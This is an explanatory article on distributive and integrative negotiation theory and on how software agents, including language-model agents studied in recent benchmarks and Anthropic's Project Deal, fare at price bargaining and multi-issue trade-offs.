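# Distributive and integrative negotiation, and why cooperative, trust-based deals are hard to automate

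## Dividing a fixed amount and enlarging it

In a negotiation, two or more parties who want partly different things look for an arrangement that each of them prefers to going its own way. Researchers distinguish two kinds. In distributive negotiation, whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two strangers haggle over a used car. In integrative negotiation, some agreements are better for both sides than others, so the parties can enlarge the total as well as argue over their shares. Textbooks also call distributive negotiation fixed-pie or zero-sum bargaining, and integrative negotiation win-win bargaining.

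People often negotiate through representatives, such as lawyers or union officials, and some now negotiate through software. A program that bargains on someone's behalf is an agent, and the person or organisation it bargains for is its principal. Some people think agents handle price negotiations well but cooperative deals badly, especially deals that rest on trust, meaning a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's choices because one expects that party not to exploit the vulnerability. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a good deal, and the terms for judging that come from research on negotiation between people.

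### One issue: a price

An issue is a point that the parties have to settle. Suppose a firm is selling a used machine and price is the only issue. A dealer has already offered the seller $400, and the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere for $500. These fallbacks are the parties' best alternatives to a negotiated agreement (BATNAs). A party's BATNA sets its reservation value, the worst result it would accept. The seller will not go below $400 and the buyer will not go above $500, so the prices between those limits form the zone of possible agreement. If the dealer had offered $550, there would be no such zone, and both parties would do better with their fallbacks.

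At a price of $450, each side is $50 better off than with its BATNA. At $470, the seller is $70 better off and the buyer $30. Every price in the zone divides the same $100 between them.

In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, the online companion to a 2003 textbook, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa illustrates distributive negotiation with an institution that wants to sell a halfway house to a developer. The seller wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one, so they haggle. Raiffa notes that they could instead be haggling over time or any other single commodity. Leaving aside the time and money spent haggling, parties in this position can waste value only by walking away when a zone of possible agreement exists.

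### Two issues: delivery and payment

Now take a buyer and a supplier who must settle how fast the supplier delivers and how early the buyer pays. Let *d* stand for delivery speed, from 0 (slowest) to 4 (fastest), and *p* for payment time, from 0 (latest) to 4 (earliest). The buyer wants fast delivery and would rather pay late. The supplier wants early payment and would rather take its time. Their scores for an agreement are:

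buyer: 20*d* + 5(4 − *p*)

supplier: 20*p* + 5(4 − *d*)

One extra step of delivery speed therefore raises the buyer's score by 20 points and lowers the supplier's by 5. One step towards earlier payment raises the supplier's score by 20 points and lowers the buyer's by 5. Each side also has a BATNA worth 35 points, perhaps a deal with an existing trading partner on mediocre terms, so both reservation values are 35.

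A package is a proposed settlement of all the issues at once. Two issues with five settings each make 25 packages. The table lists all 25, with the buyer's score before the slash and the supplier's after it.

| | *p* = 0 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 3 | *p* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | 20 / 20 | 15 / 40 | 10 / 60 | 5 / 80 | 0 / 100 |
| *d* = 1 | 40 / 15 | 35 / 35 | 30 / 55 | 25 / 75 | 20 / 95 |
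| *d* = 2 | 60 / 10 | 55 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 45 / 70 | 40 / 90 |
| *d* = 3 | 80 / 5 | 75 / 25 | 70 / 45 | 65 / 65 | 60 / 85 |
| *d* = 4 | 100 / 0 | 95 / 20 | 90 / 40 | 85 / 60 | 80 / 80 |

Ten of the 25 packages give both sides at least 35 points, and these make up the zone of possible agreement. The obvious compromise is the middle on both issues, *d* = 2 and *p* = 2, which looks fair, gives each side 50 points, and is a deal both would sign. If the supplier then speeds up delivery by two more steps, the buyer gains 40 points and the supplier loses 10. If the buyer in return pays two steps earlier, the supplier gains 40 and the buyer loses 10. Each side now has 80 points, at *d* = 4 and *p* = 4.

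This kind of exchange is called logrolling. Each side gives way on an issue that matters less to it in return for getting its way on one that matters more. The joint value of a package is the sum of the two scores, and here logrolling raised it from 100 to 160. Bargaining over the used machine could not have raised the joint value.

The gain comes from the difference in the parties' priorities, not merely from having two issues. If every step on either issue were worth 20 points to both sides, all 25 packages would have a joint value of 160, and the negotiation would be as distributive as haggling over price. A buyer and a supplier with identical priorities therefore have less to offer each other than a pair whose priorities differ.

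Some gains require no exchange. Suppose the two must also choose between two depots for the handover, and the northern one is closer for both. The choice of depot is then a compatible issue, one on which both sides want the same outcome, whether or not they know it. They only have to find this out, but they may fail to if they assume that the other side wants the opposite, an assumption psychologists call fixed-pie bias.

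### The Pareto frontier and joint value

Two common ways of judging a package can lead to different conclusions. One is to check whether it lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the table, the frontier consists of the nine packages in the bottom row and the right-hand column. From any other package, the parties can raise *d* and *p* by one step each, and both gain 15 points. Once either issue has reached 4, every change that helps one side hurts the other.

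The other way is to add up the two sides' scores. By that measure the best package is *d* = 4, *p* = 4, which gives each side 80 points, for a joint value of 160. The package *d* = 4, *p* = 2 gives the buyer 90 and the supplier 40. It is on the frontier, because no other package in the table gives one side more without giving the other less, but its joint value is only 130. The package *d* = 3, *p* = 3 also has a joint value of 130, with 65 points each, but it is not on the frontier, because both sides would do better with *d* = 4, *p* = 4. So a package on the frontier can fall far short of the highest joint value, and can even have the same joint value as a package that is off the frontier.

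Adding points across people is a convention, because the supplier's preferences do not determine the size of its points. Multiplying all the supplier's points by ten, including its reservation value, would leave its ranking of the packages unchanged. But the package with the highest sum would become *d* = 0, *p* = 4, where the buyer gets nothing and the supplier gets 1,000. The frontier would still consist of the same nine packages, because Pareto comparisons depend only on which of two packages each party prefers. A joint value is therefore meaningful only relative to the scoring scale, which the experimenter chooses in a laboratory exercise.

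The sum of the scores is more meaningful when points stand for dollars and the parties can pay each other. Suppose the buyer has 90 and the supplier 40. The supplier could ask for payment two steps earlier, which would bring both scores to 80, and then give the buyer $20 of its $40 gain. Both would be better off, with the buyer at 100 and the supplier at 60. With side payments, 90 and 40 is therefore no longer on the frontier, and both parties have a reason to look for the largest sum first. Without side payments, the supplier would have to give the buyer some other reason to agree to pay earlier.

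Raiffa proposed a procedure, the "post-settlement settlement", that relies only on Pareto comparisons. After reaching a deal, the parties ask a neutral analyst to look for another that both prefer, and the existing deal stands unless both accept the new one. A buyer and supplier whose deal was worth 50 points to each could accept one worth 80 to each without agreeing on how to weigh one side's points against the other's, and without telling the analyst their reservation values.

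### Where the distinction came from

In *Constructive Conflict*, a talk to a conference on personnel administration, the American management writer Mary Parker Follett (1925) named three ways of dealing with conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up something to have peace. In integration, the parties find a solution in which both desires have a place and neither side sacrifices anything.

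Follett's example came from a small room in the Harvard library, where another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where no one was sitting. This gave the other reader more air and kept the north wind off Follett, which was all each of them had wanted. It differs from logrolling because neither reader gave way on anything. The solution was also not among the options they started with, so a table of packages that listed "open" and "shut" would not have contained it.

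Follett objected to compromise partly because it hides what people want. In a wage dispute in Massachusetts, the lowest-paid women in the industry were earning about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could take that seriously as a single increase, so the employers still did not know what the women thought they should have. She also held that compromise does not last, because people who give up part of what they want will later try to get all of it. She cited industrial and international disputes in general but did not count how often this happens, so the claim is better read as an experienced observer's hypothesis. Her first rule for integration was to put one's cards on the table, which later writers found much harder to do than she made it sound.

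The terms "distributive" and "integrative" became established through a study of labour relations, *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (Walton and McKersie, 2nd ed. 1991, first published 1965). It treats distributive bargaining as competitive behaviour meant to influence how limited resources are divided, and integrative bargaining as problem-solving that increases the joint gain. Walton and McKersie worked largely from transcripts of negotiations. According to Walsh's *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, McKersie also asked to sit in on the United Automobile Workers' internal meetings during talks with the International Harvester Company. The union refused, but its representative Seymour Kahan agreed to brief him after each meeting.

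Those briefings fed into one of two further processes that Walton and McKersie described, which McKersie thought were the book's original contribution. One is the bargaining within each side over what it wants, since a union or a company rarely has a single set of priorities. The other, attitudinal structuring, is negotiators' efforts to manage their relationship and how the parties feel about each other. Neither process appears in the buyer and supplier example, where each side arrives with a finished scoring formula and no feelings about the other.

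*Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher and William Ury, brought the integrative idea to a mass readership in 1981. Its central advice is to negotiate over interests, the reasons behind a demand, instead of positions, the demands themselves. In Follett's library example, the positions were "open" and "shut", and the interests were fresh air and no draught. Lax and Sebenius (2006) credited Fisher, Ury and their later co-author Bruce Patton with doing more than any other experts to show the value of bargaining over interests. The principle was close to Follett's and differed mainly in how many people it reached. The book had sold nearly four million copies by 2002.

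Raiffa made negotiation calculable. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls teaching a negotiation course at Harvard Business School in the late 1970s, where students were graded partly on their results in simulated negotiations. *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) grew out of that course. In the 2003 revision, he advises the parties to together draw up a template that lists the issues and the possible resolutions of each. Each side then privately scores the template and works out its BATNA and reservation value. The buyer and supplier table is a small template with both sides' scores filled in.

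Raiffa found that joint gains come mainly from differences in how the parties score the template. He showed that parties can also build deals on other differences they may have, such as how likely they think an event is, how much risk they will bear, or how much they mind waiting for money. He was surprised that untrained students in his simulations reached widely varying agreements and often left joint gains unclaimed, even though they had a scored template and an exact reservation value. Not knowing their own preferences cannot explain this result, since the exercise supplied them.

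In *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), Lax and Sebenius described how the two kinds of bargaining interfere with each other. They saw a tension between creating value, which means raising the total an agreement is worth to the parties, and claiming value, which means taking a share of that total. They argued against both handbooks that taught only toughness and handbooks that promised everyone could win.

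### Why most negotiations contain both

Parties who create value together still disagree over how to divide it. In the buyer and supplier example, five of the nine frontier packages meet both reservation values, and the parties rank those five in opposite orders. The buyer prefers *d* = 4, *p* = 2, which gives it 90 points, and the supplier prefers *d* = 2, *p* = 4, which gives it 90 as well. A buyer who has seen the whole table has good reason to argue for fast delivery and stay vague about early payment.

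Lax and Sebenius opened their book with a case in which claiming nearly destroyed a deal. The metallurgist Les Winston had left a firm named Ammetal and built a business on a new production process. Ammetal sued, and each side privately thought it had about an even chance of winning in court. In settlement talks, they haggled over a royalty. Winston had raised his offer to 15 per cent of revenue for five years, and Ammetal demanded 50 per cent for ten. Meanwhile, Winston had discovered a far cheaper process that would make Ammetal's planned new plant obsolete. A joint venture to exploit it would have suited both sides better than any royalty. But Ammetal thought the discovery was a bluff, and Winston could not prove it was real without revealing a process that Ammetal might steal.

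A friend suggested that Winston offer a 60 per cent royalty on his existing operation, more than Ammetal was asking. Only someone who really had the new process could afford this, so the offer would show that he was telling the truth. His concession on the royalty, a distributive issue, gave Ammetal the information it needed to make an integrative deal, and Winston ended up heading a joint venture inside the company.

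Raiffa was more optimistic about candour. He called the ideal, in which both sides tell each other everything, "full, open, truthful exchange", and reported with some surprise that business deals often come close to it. This is one practitioner's impression, and he contrasted such deals with the settlement of long-running disputes. That contrast suggests that Winston's lawsuit, a week from trial, is one of the harder cases for candour.

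Even a negotiation over price alone can become partly integrative. Suppose the owner of a small company will not sell for less than $120,000 and a buyer will pay no more than $100,000, so there is no zone of possible agreement. The owner, however, thinks the company's new product has an 80 per cent chance of success, while the buyer thinks 20 per cent. They agree on $80,000 now and another $60,000 if the product succeeds. The owner expects to receive $128,000 on average and the buyer expects to pay $92,000. If neither minds the risk, each believes the deal is $8,000 better than their limit, though one of them is probably wrong about the product.

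Cases like this have led some scholars to distrust the labels. *Moving Negotiation Theory from the Tower of Babel*, a post on the blog Indisputably about the field's jargon, reports Sebenius's objection that dividing money is not inherently distributive or integrative, and Andrea Schneider's complaint that the two terms confuse general approaches to negotiation with particular tasks. In *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015) put much of the blame on careless readers. Walton and McKersie meant a spectrum, with tactics suited to different circumstances, but later users turned it into a choice between good and bad bargaining. Lipsky and colleagues add that hardly any negotiation is entirely one kind or the other.

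The labels stay useful if they describe the agreements open to the parties, not how the parties behave. The buyer and supplier are in an integrative negotiation even if they shout at each other and settle at 50 and 50, because other packages would have been better for both. Two people who politely split the difference on the price of a used machine are in a distributive negotiation.

### The claim about software

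In these terms, the opinion about agents becomes a testable claim that integrative deals are harder for software to reach than splits of a fixed amount. An agent selling the used machine needs its principal's lowest price and a rule for making concessions. An agent for the buyer or the supplier needs information about how much each issue matters to its principal and at least a rough estimate of what matters to the other side, which may prefer not to say. However, once both scoring formulas are known, a computer can check all 25 packages in an instant, which Raiffa's students did not manage to do by talking.

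Counting signed agreements will not test the claim. A deal that gives each principal 50 points beats both reservation values and counts as a success, even though each could have had 30 points more.

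## How software bargains over a price

An agent that haggles over a single price can be a very small program. It needs a limit (its principal's reservation value), an opening offer, a deadline, and a rule for how fast to concede from the opening offer toward the limit. Because price is the only issue, it does not need to work out the other side's priorities.

### A rule for conceding

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, gave a rule that researchers still build on. It ties each offer to the share of the available time that has passed:

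offer(*t*) = open + (*t*/*T*)^(1/*b*) × (limit − open)

Here *t* is the time elapsed, *T* is the deadline, and *b* is a number the designer picks. The term (limit − open) is the total distance the agent is willing to move. The term in front of it is the share of that distance the agent has conceded so far. This share rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline.

Take a buyer that opens at $60, will pay at most $100, has 10 rounds, and uses *b* = 0.5, so that the exponent 1/*b* is 2. At *t* = 5, half the time has gone. Half squared is a quarter, so the buyer has given up a quarter of its $40 and offers $70. The same buyer with other values of *b* would make these offers:

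| | *t* = 0 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 8 | *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.1 | $60.00 | $60.00 | $60.04 | $64.29 | $100.00 |
| *b* = 0.5 | $60.00 | $61.60 | $70.00 | $85.60 | $100.00 |
| *b* = 1 | $60.00 | $68.00 | $80.00 | $92.00 | $100.00 |
| *b* = 5 | $60.00 | $88.99 | $94.82 | $98.25 | $100.00 |

When *b* is below 1, the buyer makes most of its concessions near the end. Faratin and colleagues call this a Boulware tactic, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive famous for refusing to move from his first offer. When *b* is above 1, the buyer makes most of its concessions early, which they call a Conceder tactic.

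The agent also needs a rule for when to accept. It compares the latest offer it has received with the one it would send next, and accepts if the received offer is at least as good for it. Suppose the seller opens at $120, will not go below $80, and concedes steadily (*b* = 1) towards the same deadline. The buyer makes offers at even times and the seller at odd times. At *t* = 7 the seller asks for $92. The buyer with *b* = 0.5 would next offer $85.60, so it rejects $92 and sends that offer. The seller accepts because its next demand would have been $84. If the buyer had also conceded steadily, the price would have been $92.

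Holding out therefore gets the buyer a better price from this seller, but it is risky if both sides do it. If both used *b* = 0.1, then at *t* = 9 the buyer would offer $73.95 and the seller would ask for $106.05. They would be about $32 apart with a tenth of the time left, even though both would accept any price from $80 to $100.

Faratin and colleagues also describe tactics that respond to how many other agents are available to deal with, and tactics that copy the other side's last concession. An agent can combine these with time-based tactics, for example by weighting time three times as heavily as imitation. Their model covers contracts with several issues, but their experiments involved only one client and one supplier negotiating a price.

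### One scale and one score

Using a single scale removes a lot of work. The buyer's offers only rise and the seller's only fall, so neither program has to search for a different kind of deal. Each program can stay within its limit by comparing the price with that limit once before each message.

The results are also easy to score. At $85.60, the buyer in the example gets $14.40 of the $20 between the two limits, or 72 per cent. Both sides measure their gains in dollars, which avoids the problem of comparing points. A tester who sets both limits can run thousands of simulated negotiations, count each missed deal as zero, and rank the programs by the average share they win.

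### What theory predicts

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked which agreement two rational parties should reach if it had to meet four conditions. The agreement should lie on the Pareto frontier and treat parties in identical positions alike. It should also stay the same if either party measures its gains in different units, or if options the parties had not chosen disappear. Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all four conditions is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains over having no deal.

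If neither the buyer nor the seller above minds risk, this means choosing the price *p* that makes (100 − *p*) × (*p* − 80) as large as possible. That price is $90, which gives each side $10. Maximizing joint value would not single out this price, because the total is $20 at every price in the zone.

Nash's solution gives an agreement but no procedure for reaching it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein supplied one in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay multiplies its value to them by a discount factor δ. If δ is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

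Suppose the proposer in any round can secure a share *x*. A party that rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and can secure *x* then, which is worth δ*x* to it today. The current proposer therefore has to offer δ*x* and can keep the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches half each, as in Nash's solution. When the parties differ in patience, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's. It gets 71 per cent if its factor is 0.9 and the other side's is 0.8, and 36 per cent if the two factors are swapped.

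The parties in Rubinstein's model settle in the first round, because both can work out what delay would lead to. The two agents with concession rules needed most of their ten rounds, but neither knew the other's limit, and the theory gives much less definite answers when each side's valuation is private.

### British Telecom's agents

The concession rule came out of a British Telecom project to automate how the company prepared quotations for business customers who needed a network. Up to six departments took part, including sales, design and legal, and the system, called ADEPT, used an agent to represent each one. The agents negotiated over prices, completion times, quality and the penalties for missing a deadline.

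Binmore and Vulkan, two game theorists who worked with the team on ADEPT's negotiation software, had doubts about it. In *Applying Game Theory to Automated Negotiation* (1997), they pointed out that ADEPT's agents followed rules of thumb taken from good practice among human negotiators. A programmer who copies such a rule may not know which circumstances made it work, and once the rule is in use, somebody else can write an agent to exploit it.

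The deadline was one such weakness. If a seller knows the buyer's limit and deadline, it can refuse every offer until the last moment and then demand a cent less than the limit, leaving the buyer to choose between saving a cent and getting no deal. The formula above makes this even easier. Its offer at the deadline always equals the buyer's limit, so a seller who knows only the deadline, and can outlast it, just has to wait for the $100 offer. Faratin and colleagues noted that Boulware tactics presuppose a narrow range of prices, so that the last offer is not far from the first, but the range here is $60 to $100.

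ADEPT also ended its negotiations at a fixed time that the agents knew or could learn, so in effect they all had a public deadline. Binmore and Vulkan suggested stopping at a random time instead.

The principals caused some of the trouble. In an electronic marketplace experiment at MIT, users consistently lied to agents they had designed themselves, because they thought they would get more by seeming tougher than they were. Similar problems occurred with ADEPT. If the buyer in the example falsely tells its agent that its limit is $85, the agent will walk away from a seller who needs $90, and both sides lose a deal they wanted. Binmore and Vulkan argued that principals should tell a well-designed agent the truth, because the agent does any useful pretending itself.

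They hoped to build such agents by replacing the rules of thumb with strategies derived from game theory. For a buyer with many possible suppliers, they recommended an auction rather than haggling, partly because software can do the calculations easily.

### Language models that haggle

Designers can use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to build a price agent without writing a formula. The designer writes an instruction, called a prompt, that states the goal and the price limit, and the model produces both the offers and the conversation around them. Such an agent is quick to set up, but the model may not follow the limit, because it is only a written instruction.

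Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested how often models broke such limits. They collected 100 real products, from electronics to cars and houses, and used 50 in their experiments. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. At that lowest budget, the right move is to walk away.

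The nine models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. As buyers, the smaller Qwen model went over budget 11.8 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The same two weak models also agreed most often to sell below cost. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an account of the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone.

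A weak agent also got a worse price when it stayed within its limit. Zhu and colleagues used two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as their baseline, then replaced either the buyer or the seller with a weaker model. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more. Weak sellers fared worse than weak buyers, and GPT-3.5 earned 14 per cent less than the baseline seller.

Stanford HAI describes this as a loss of up to 14 per cent in profit, but 14 per cent is the fall in the average selling price, from $1,423,090 to $1,221,980. The goods cost the seller the same in both cases, so the percentage loss in profit must have been larger. The comparison uses only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and because some of these were for houses, a few expensive items probably account for most of the average.

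Some agents also failed in ways that would be odd in a human buyer. Some told the seller their budget when asked, then paid more than the retail price because the seller raised its demand to match. Others kept pressing for a discount after the seller had named its final price, until the 30-round limit ended the talks. Agents also bargained less hard when their budgets were generous, and their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points larger at the budget where they did best than at the one where they did worst.

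The old concession formula also has this last fault. It ties the offer to what the principal is able to pay, which is a poor guide to what the principal should offer. If the buyer's limit rises from $100 to $120, its offer at *t* = 5 rises from $70 to $75, even though nothing about the seller has changed.

Developers can put fixed rules back around a model. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) defined a set of legal moves, based partly on the work of Faratin and colleagues, and used a program to check each message before the other agent received it. They tested this on a two-issue task with two small Llama models from Meta. Both models reached agreement in all 30 trials when they had to use structured messages, compared with 90 and 93 per cent in free conversation.

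The improvement is smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read one model's three apparent failures and found that two were real agreements their software had misread. A similar check could still enforce a price limit, which takes a single comparison.

However, agents do not always bid honestly, even when the rules make honesty the best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder gains nothing by misstating what the item is worth to it. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every time with either model. One model bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while the other did so once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100.

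### What stronger models still get wrong

The models in the 2025 study are now old, and stronger ones break their limits much less often. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them leading systems in spring 2026, in bargaining over a single price. Each model played 1,800 negotiations against the same simulated counterparts, whose limits, urgency and attitude it could not see. In a third of these negotiations, no price suited both sides. Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in these cases, and the other did so in 0.17 per cent of them.

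The models differed much more in how well they bargained. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues included three simple programs that move a fixed percentage of the remaining distance toward their limit with each offer. They also calculated the best strategy for a negotiator who knows how the simulator works but not the hidden limit in a particular case. The table shows some results for negotiations where a deal was possible.

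| Agent | Deals closed | Share of the zone won | Result relative to the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| Program conceding 30% per offer | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Program conceding 1% per offer | 92.2% | 27.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 22.2% |

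Doubao closed the most deals of any model but won a much smaller share than Claude Opus 4.6, so even when price is the only issue, the number of deals is a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. The simple programs beat GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and lost to the other twelve. But they are weak opponents because they ignore both time and the other side's behaviour. The strategy that did better overall than every model was also a conventional calculation, though it had the advantage of information about the simulator.

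All 13 models won less in negotiations where the counterpart's messages gave real clues to its attitude than in those where the messages gave almost none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much to a friendly counterpart and reacting badly to pressure.

Better information did not always help either. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1 per cent of its gap to the best strategy when it received the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. It closed the whole gap when given the true values, so its difficulty was in acting well under uncertainty.

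A second large experiment, reported in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), bears directly on Rubinstein's theory. It comprised 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents negotiated a quantity as well as a payment, and only the buyer knew the state of demand. They agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. Under the experiment's assumptions about how delay reduces a deal's value, the slow pace lost the parties between 21 and 34 per cent of the value they could have created.

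The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. This fits the other results. Strong models now keep to their principal's limit, but weak ones need a separate check.

As Rubinstein's model predicts, the split depended mostly on patience. The discount factors stated in the prompts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Rubinstein's theory treats patience as a characteristic of the party, but a firm can choose how patiently its agent bargains, so a firm that needs a deal soon can tell its agent to act as if it could wait. Liang and Xu found, however, that the best setting depends on the model and on whether the agent is buying or selling.

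The results also depended on which company supplied the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. A company that picks a model for its general ability may unknowingly get one that concedes easily when selling.

### Project Deal

Simulations cannot show whether people are content with what an agent does for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested agents with real people in *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, 69 of its employees traded their own belongings through agents. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system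 without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

Anthropic ran three more versions of the market alongside the real one, with the same people and items. Two of the four markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were large, since the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

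Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for that, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on what sellers earned. They also didn't significantly change what buyers paid or how likely an item was to sell. Together with Liang and Xu's result, this suggests that the numbers an agent works from matter more than its manner, though the two experiments used different models and very different markets.

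The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. The group was small, and they were ranking everything they had bought and sold, not just the prices. Still, someone who sees only one deal can't easily tell that a better agent would have got $65 for the bike.

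The conditions were also unusually friendly. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and they were spending Anthropic's money. One asked his agent to make sure people thought of him as nice and "not a haggler". Companies trading for profit would have more reason to look for weaknesses in each other's agents.

An agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that a lower price would not have fixed.

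## Finding trades across several issues when preferences are known

Suppose an agent has an exact scoring table from its principal, with points for every option on every issue. It would then know that a second identical snowboard is worth nothing. Getting such a table from a principal, which is called preference elicitation, is itself hard. Even with the table, the agent must still find packages that score well for its principal and work out which of them the other side would accept, without seeing the other side's table.

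### Counting the packages

The buyer and supplier had two issues with five settings each, which made 25 packages. Each additional issue with five settings multiplies the number of packages by five. Five issues make 3,125 packages, ten make nearly 10 million, and thirty make about 9 × 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion packages a second would need almost 30,000 years to check every package for thirty issues. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) note in *Automated Negotiation* that an agreement can cover hundreds of issues, including quality, timings and penalties.

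The number of possible packages causes little difficulty when the issues are independent, so that a package's score is the sum of separate scores for each issue, as in the buyer's and supplier's formulas. An agent can find its principal's favourite among the 9 × 10²⁰ packages by picking the best option on each issue, which means looking at 150 numbers. A computer that had both sides' tables could find the highest joint value in the same way, by picking the option with the highest combined score on each issue.

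It could find the whole Pareto frontier almost as easily. It would go through the issues one at a time and record the supplier's highest possible total for each total the buyer could have reached so far. If the buyer's points are whole numbers that add up to at most 100, there are only 101 totals to track, and thirty issues take about 15,000 steps.

### When issues interact

The value of an outcome on one issue often depends on how the parties settle another. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest between negotiation programs, designed its 2025 main league around this difficulty. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a buyer wants ten units of a product and negotiates with several sellers in turn. Buying six units from the first seller is a good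 start if the later sellers supply four more, but not if the buyer ends up with sixteen. The buyer can't evaluate the first deal without guessing how the later ones will turn out, and the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the number of deals.

Many entrants ran into what Aydoğan and colleagues call a "memory explosion". Two agents, RUFL and SAC Agent, tied for first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL built a tree of possible later deals, estimated how likely each was, and stopped at a fixed depth to save time. SAC Agent treated each deal as if no more would follow. Looking ahead therefore brought no visible advantage over a good rule for conceding in this contest, although Aydoğan and colleagues say that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance.

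Finding the best package is hard even in a single negotiation when the value of an option on one issue depends on what is chosen on others. The problem is NP-hard in general even if these interactions involve only two issues at a time, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Sometimes even scoring one proposal is hard. Suppose two haulage firms want to swap delivery jobs. Each proposal assigns the jobs to the firms, and its value to a firm depends on the shortest route through all the addresses that firm would have to visit. Finding that route is the travelling salesman problem, which is also NP-hard. Good software can handle a few dozen stops quickly, but an agent comparing a million proposals has to plan a million routes, so it will probably settle for rough estimates.

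Designers can reduce the number of combinations to search if they know which issues interact. They draw a utility graph, which has a point for each issue and a line between any two that affect each other. If thirty issues with five options each fall into six separate clusters of five, a computer can search each cluster's 3,125 combinations separately, for a total of 18,750. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) applies these graphs to negotiations with interdependent issues.

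### Trading without the other side's table

The concession rule from the British Telecom project treats each issue separately and can only give ground, so it never asks for more on one issue in return for less on another. Its designers later added a way of logrolling, described in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002). The agent keeps its own score fixed at the level of its last offer. Of all the packages with that score, it sends the one most similar to the other side's latest offer.

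The agent gives up nothing by doing this, because every package it considers is worth the same to its principal. The other side presumably likes its own latest proposal, so it is more likely to accept a package close to that proposal.

In the earlier example of the buyer and supplier, *d* is delivery speed and *p* is payment time. The buyer opens with *d* = 3, *p* = 0, which is worth 80 points to it and 5 to the supplier. The supplier replies with *d* = 0, *p* = 3, which is worth 80 to the supplier and 5 to the buyer. The buyer then looks for other packages worth 80 points to it. The table of 25 has only one, *d* = 4, *p* = 4.

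The buyer measures similarity on an issue by dividing the gap between two settings by 4 and subtracting the result from 1. Because the buyer doesn't know the supplier's priorities, it gives both issues equal weight.

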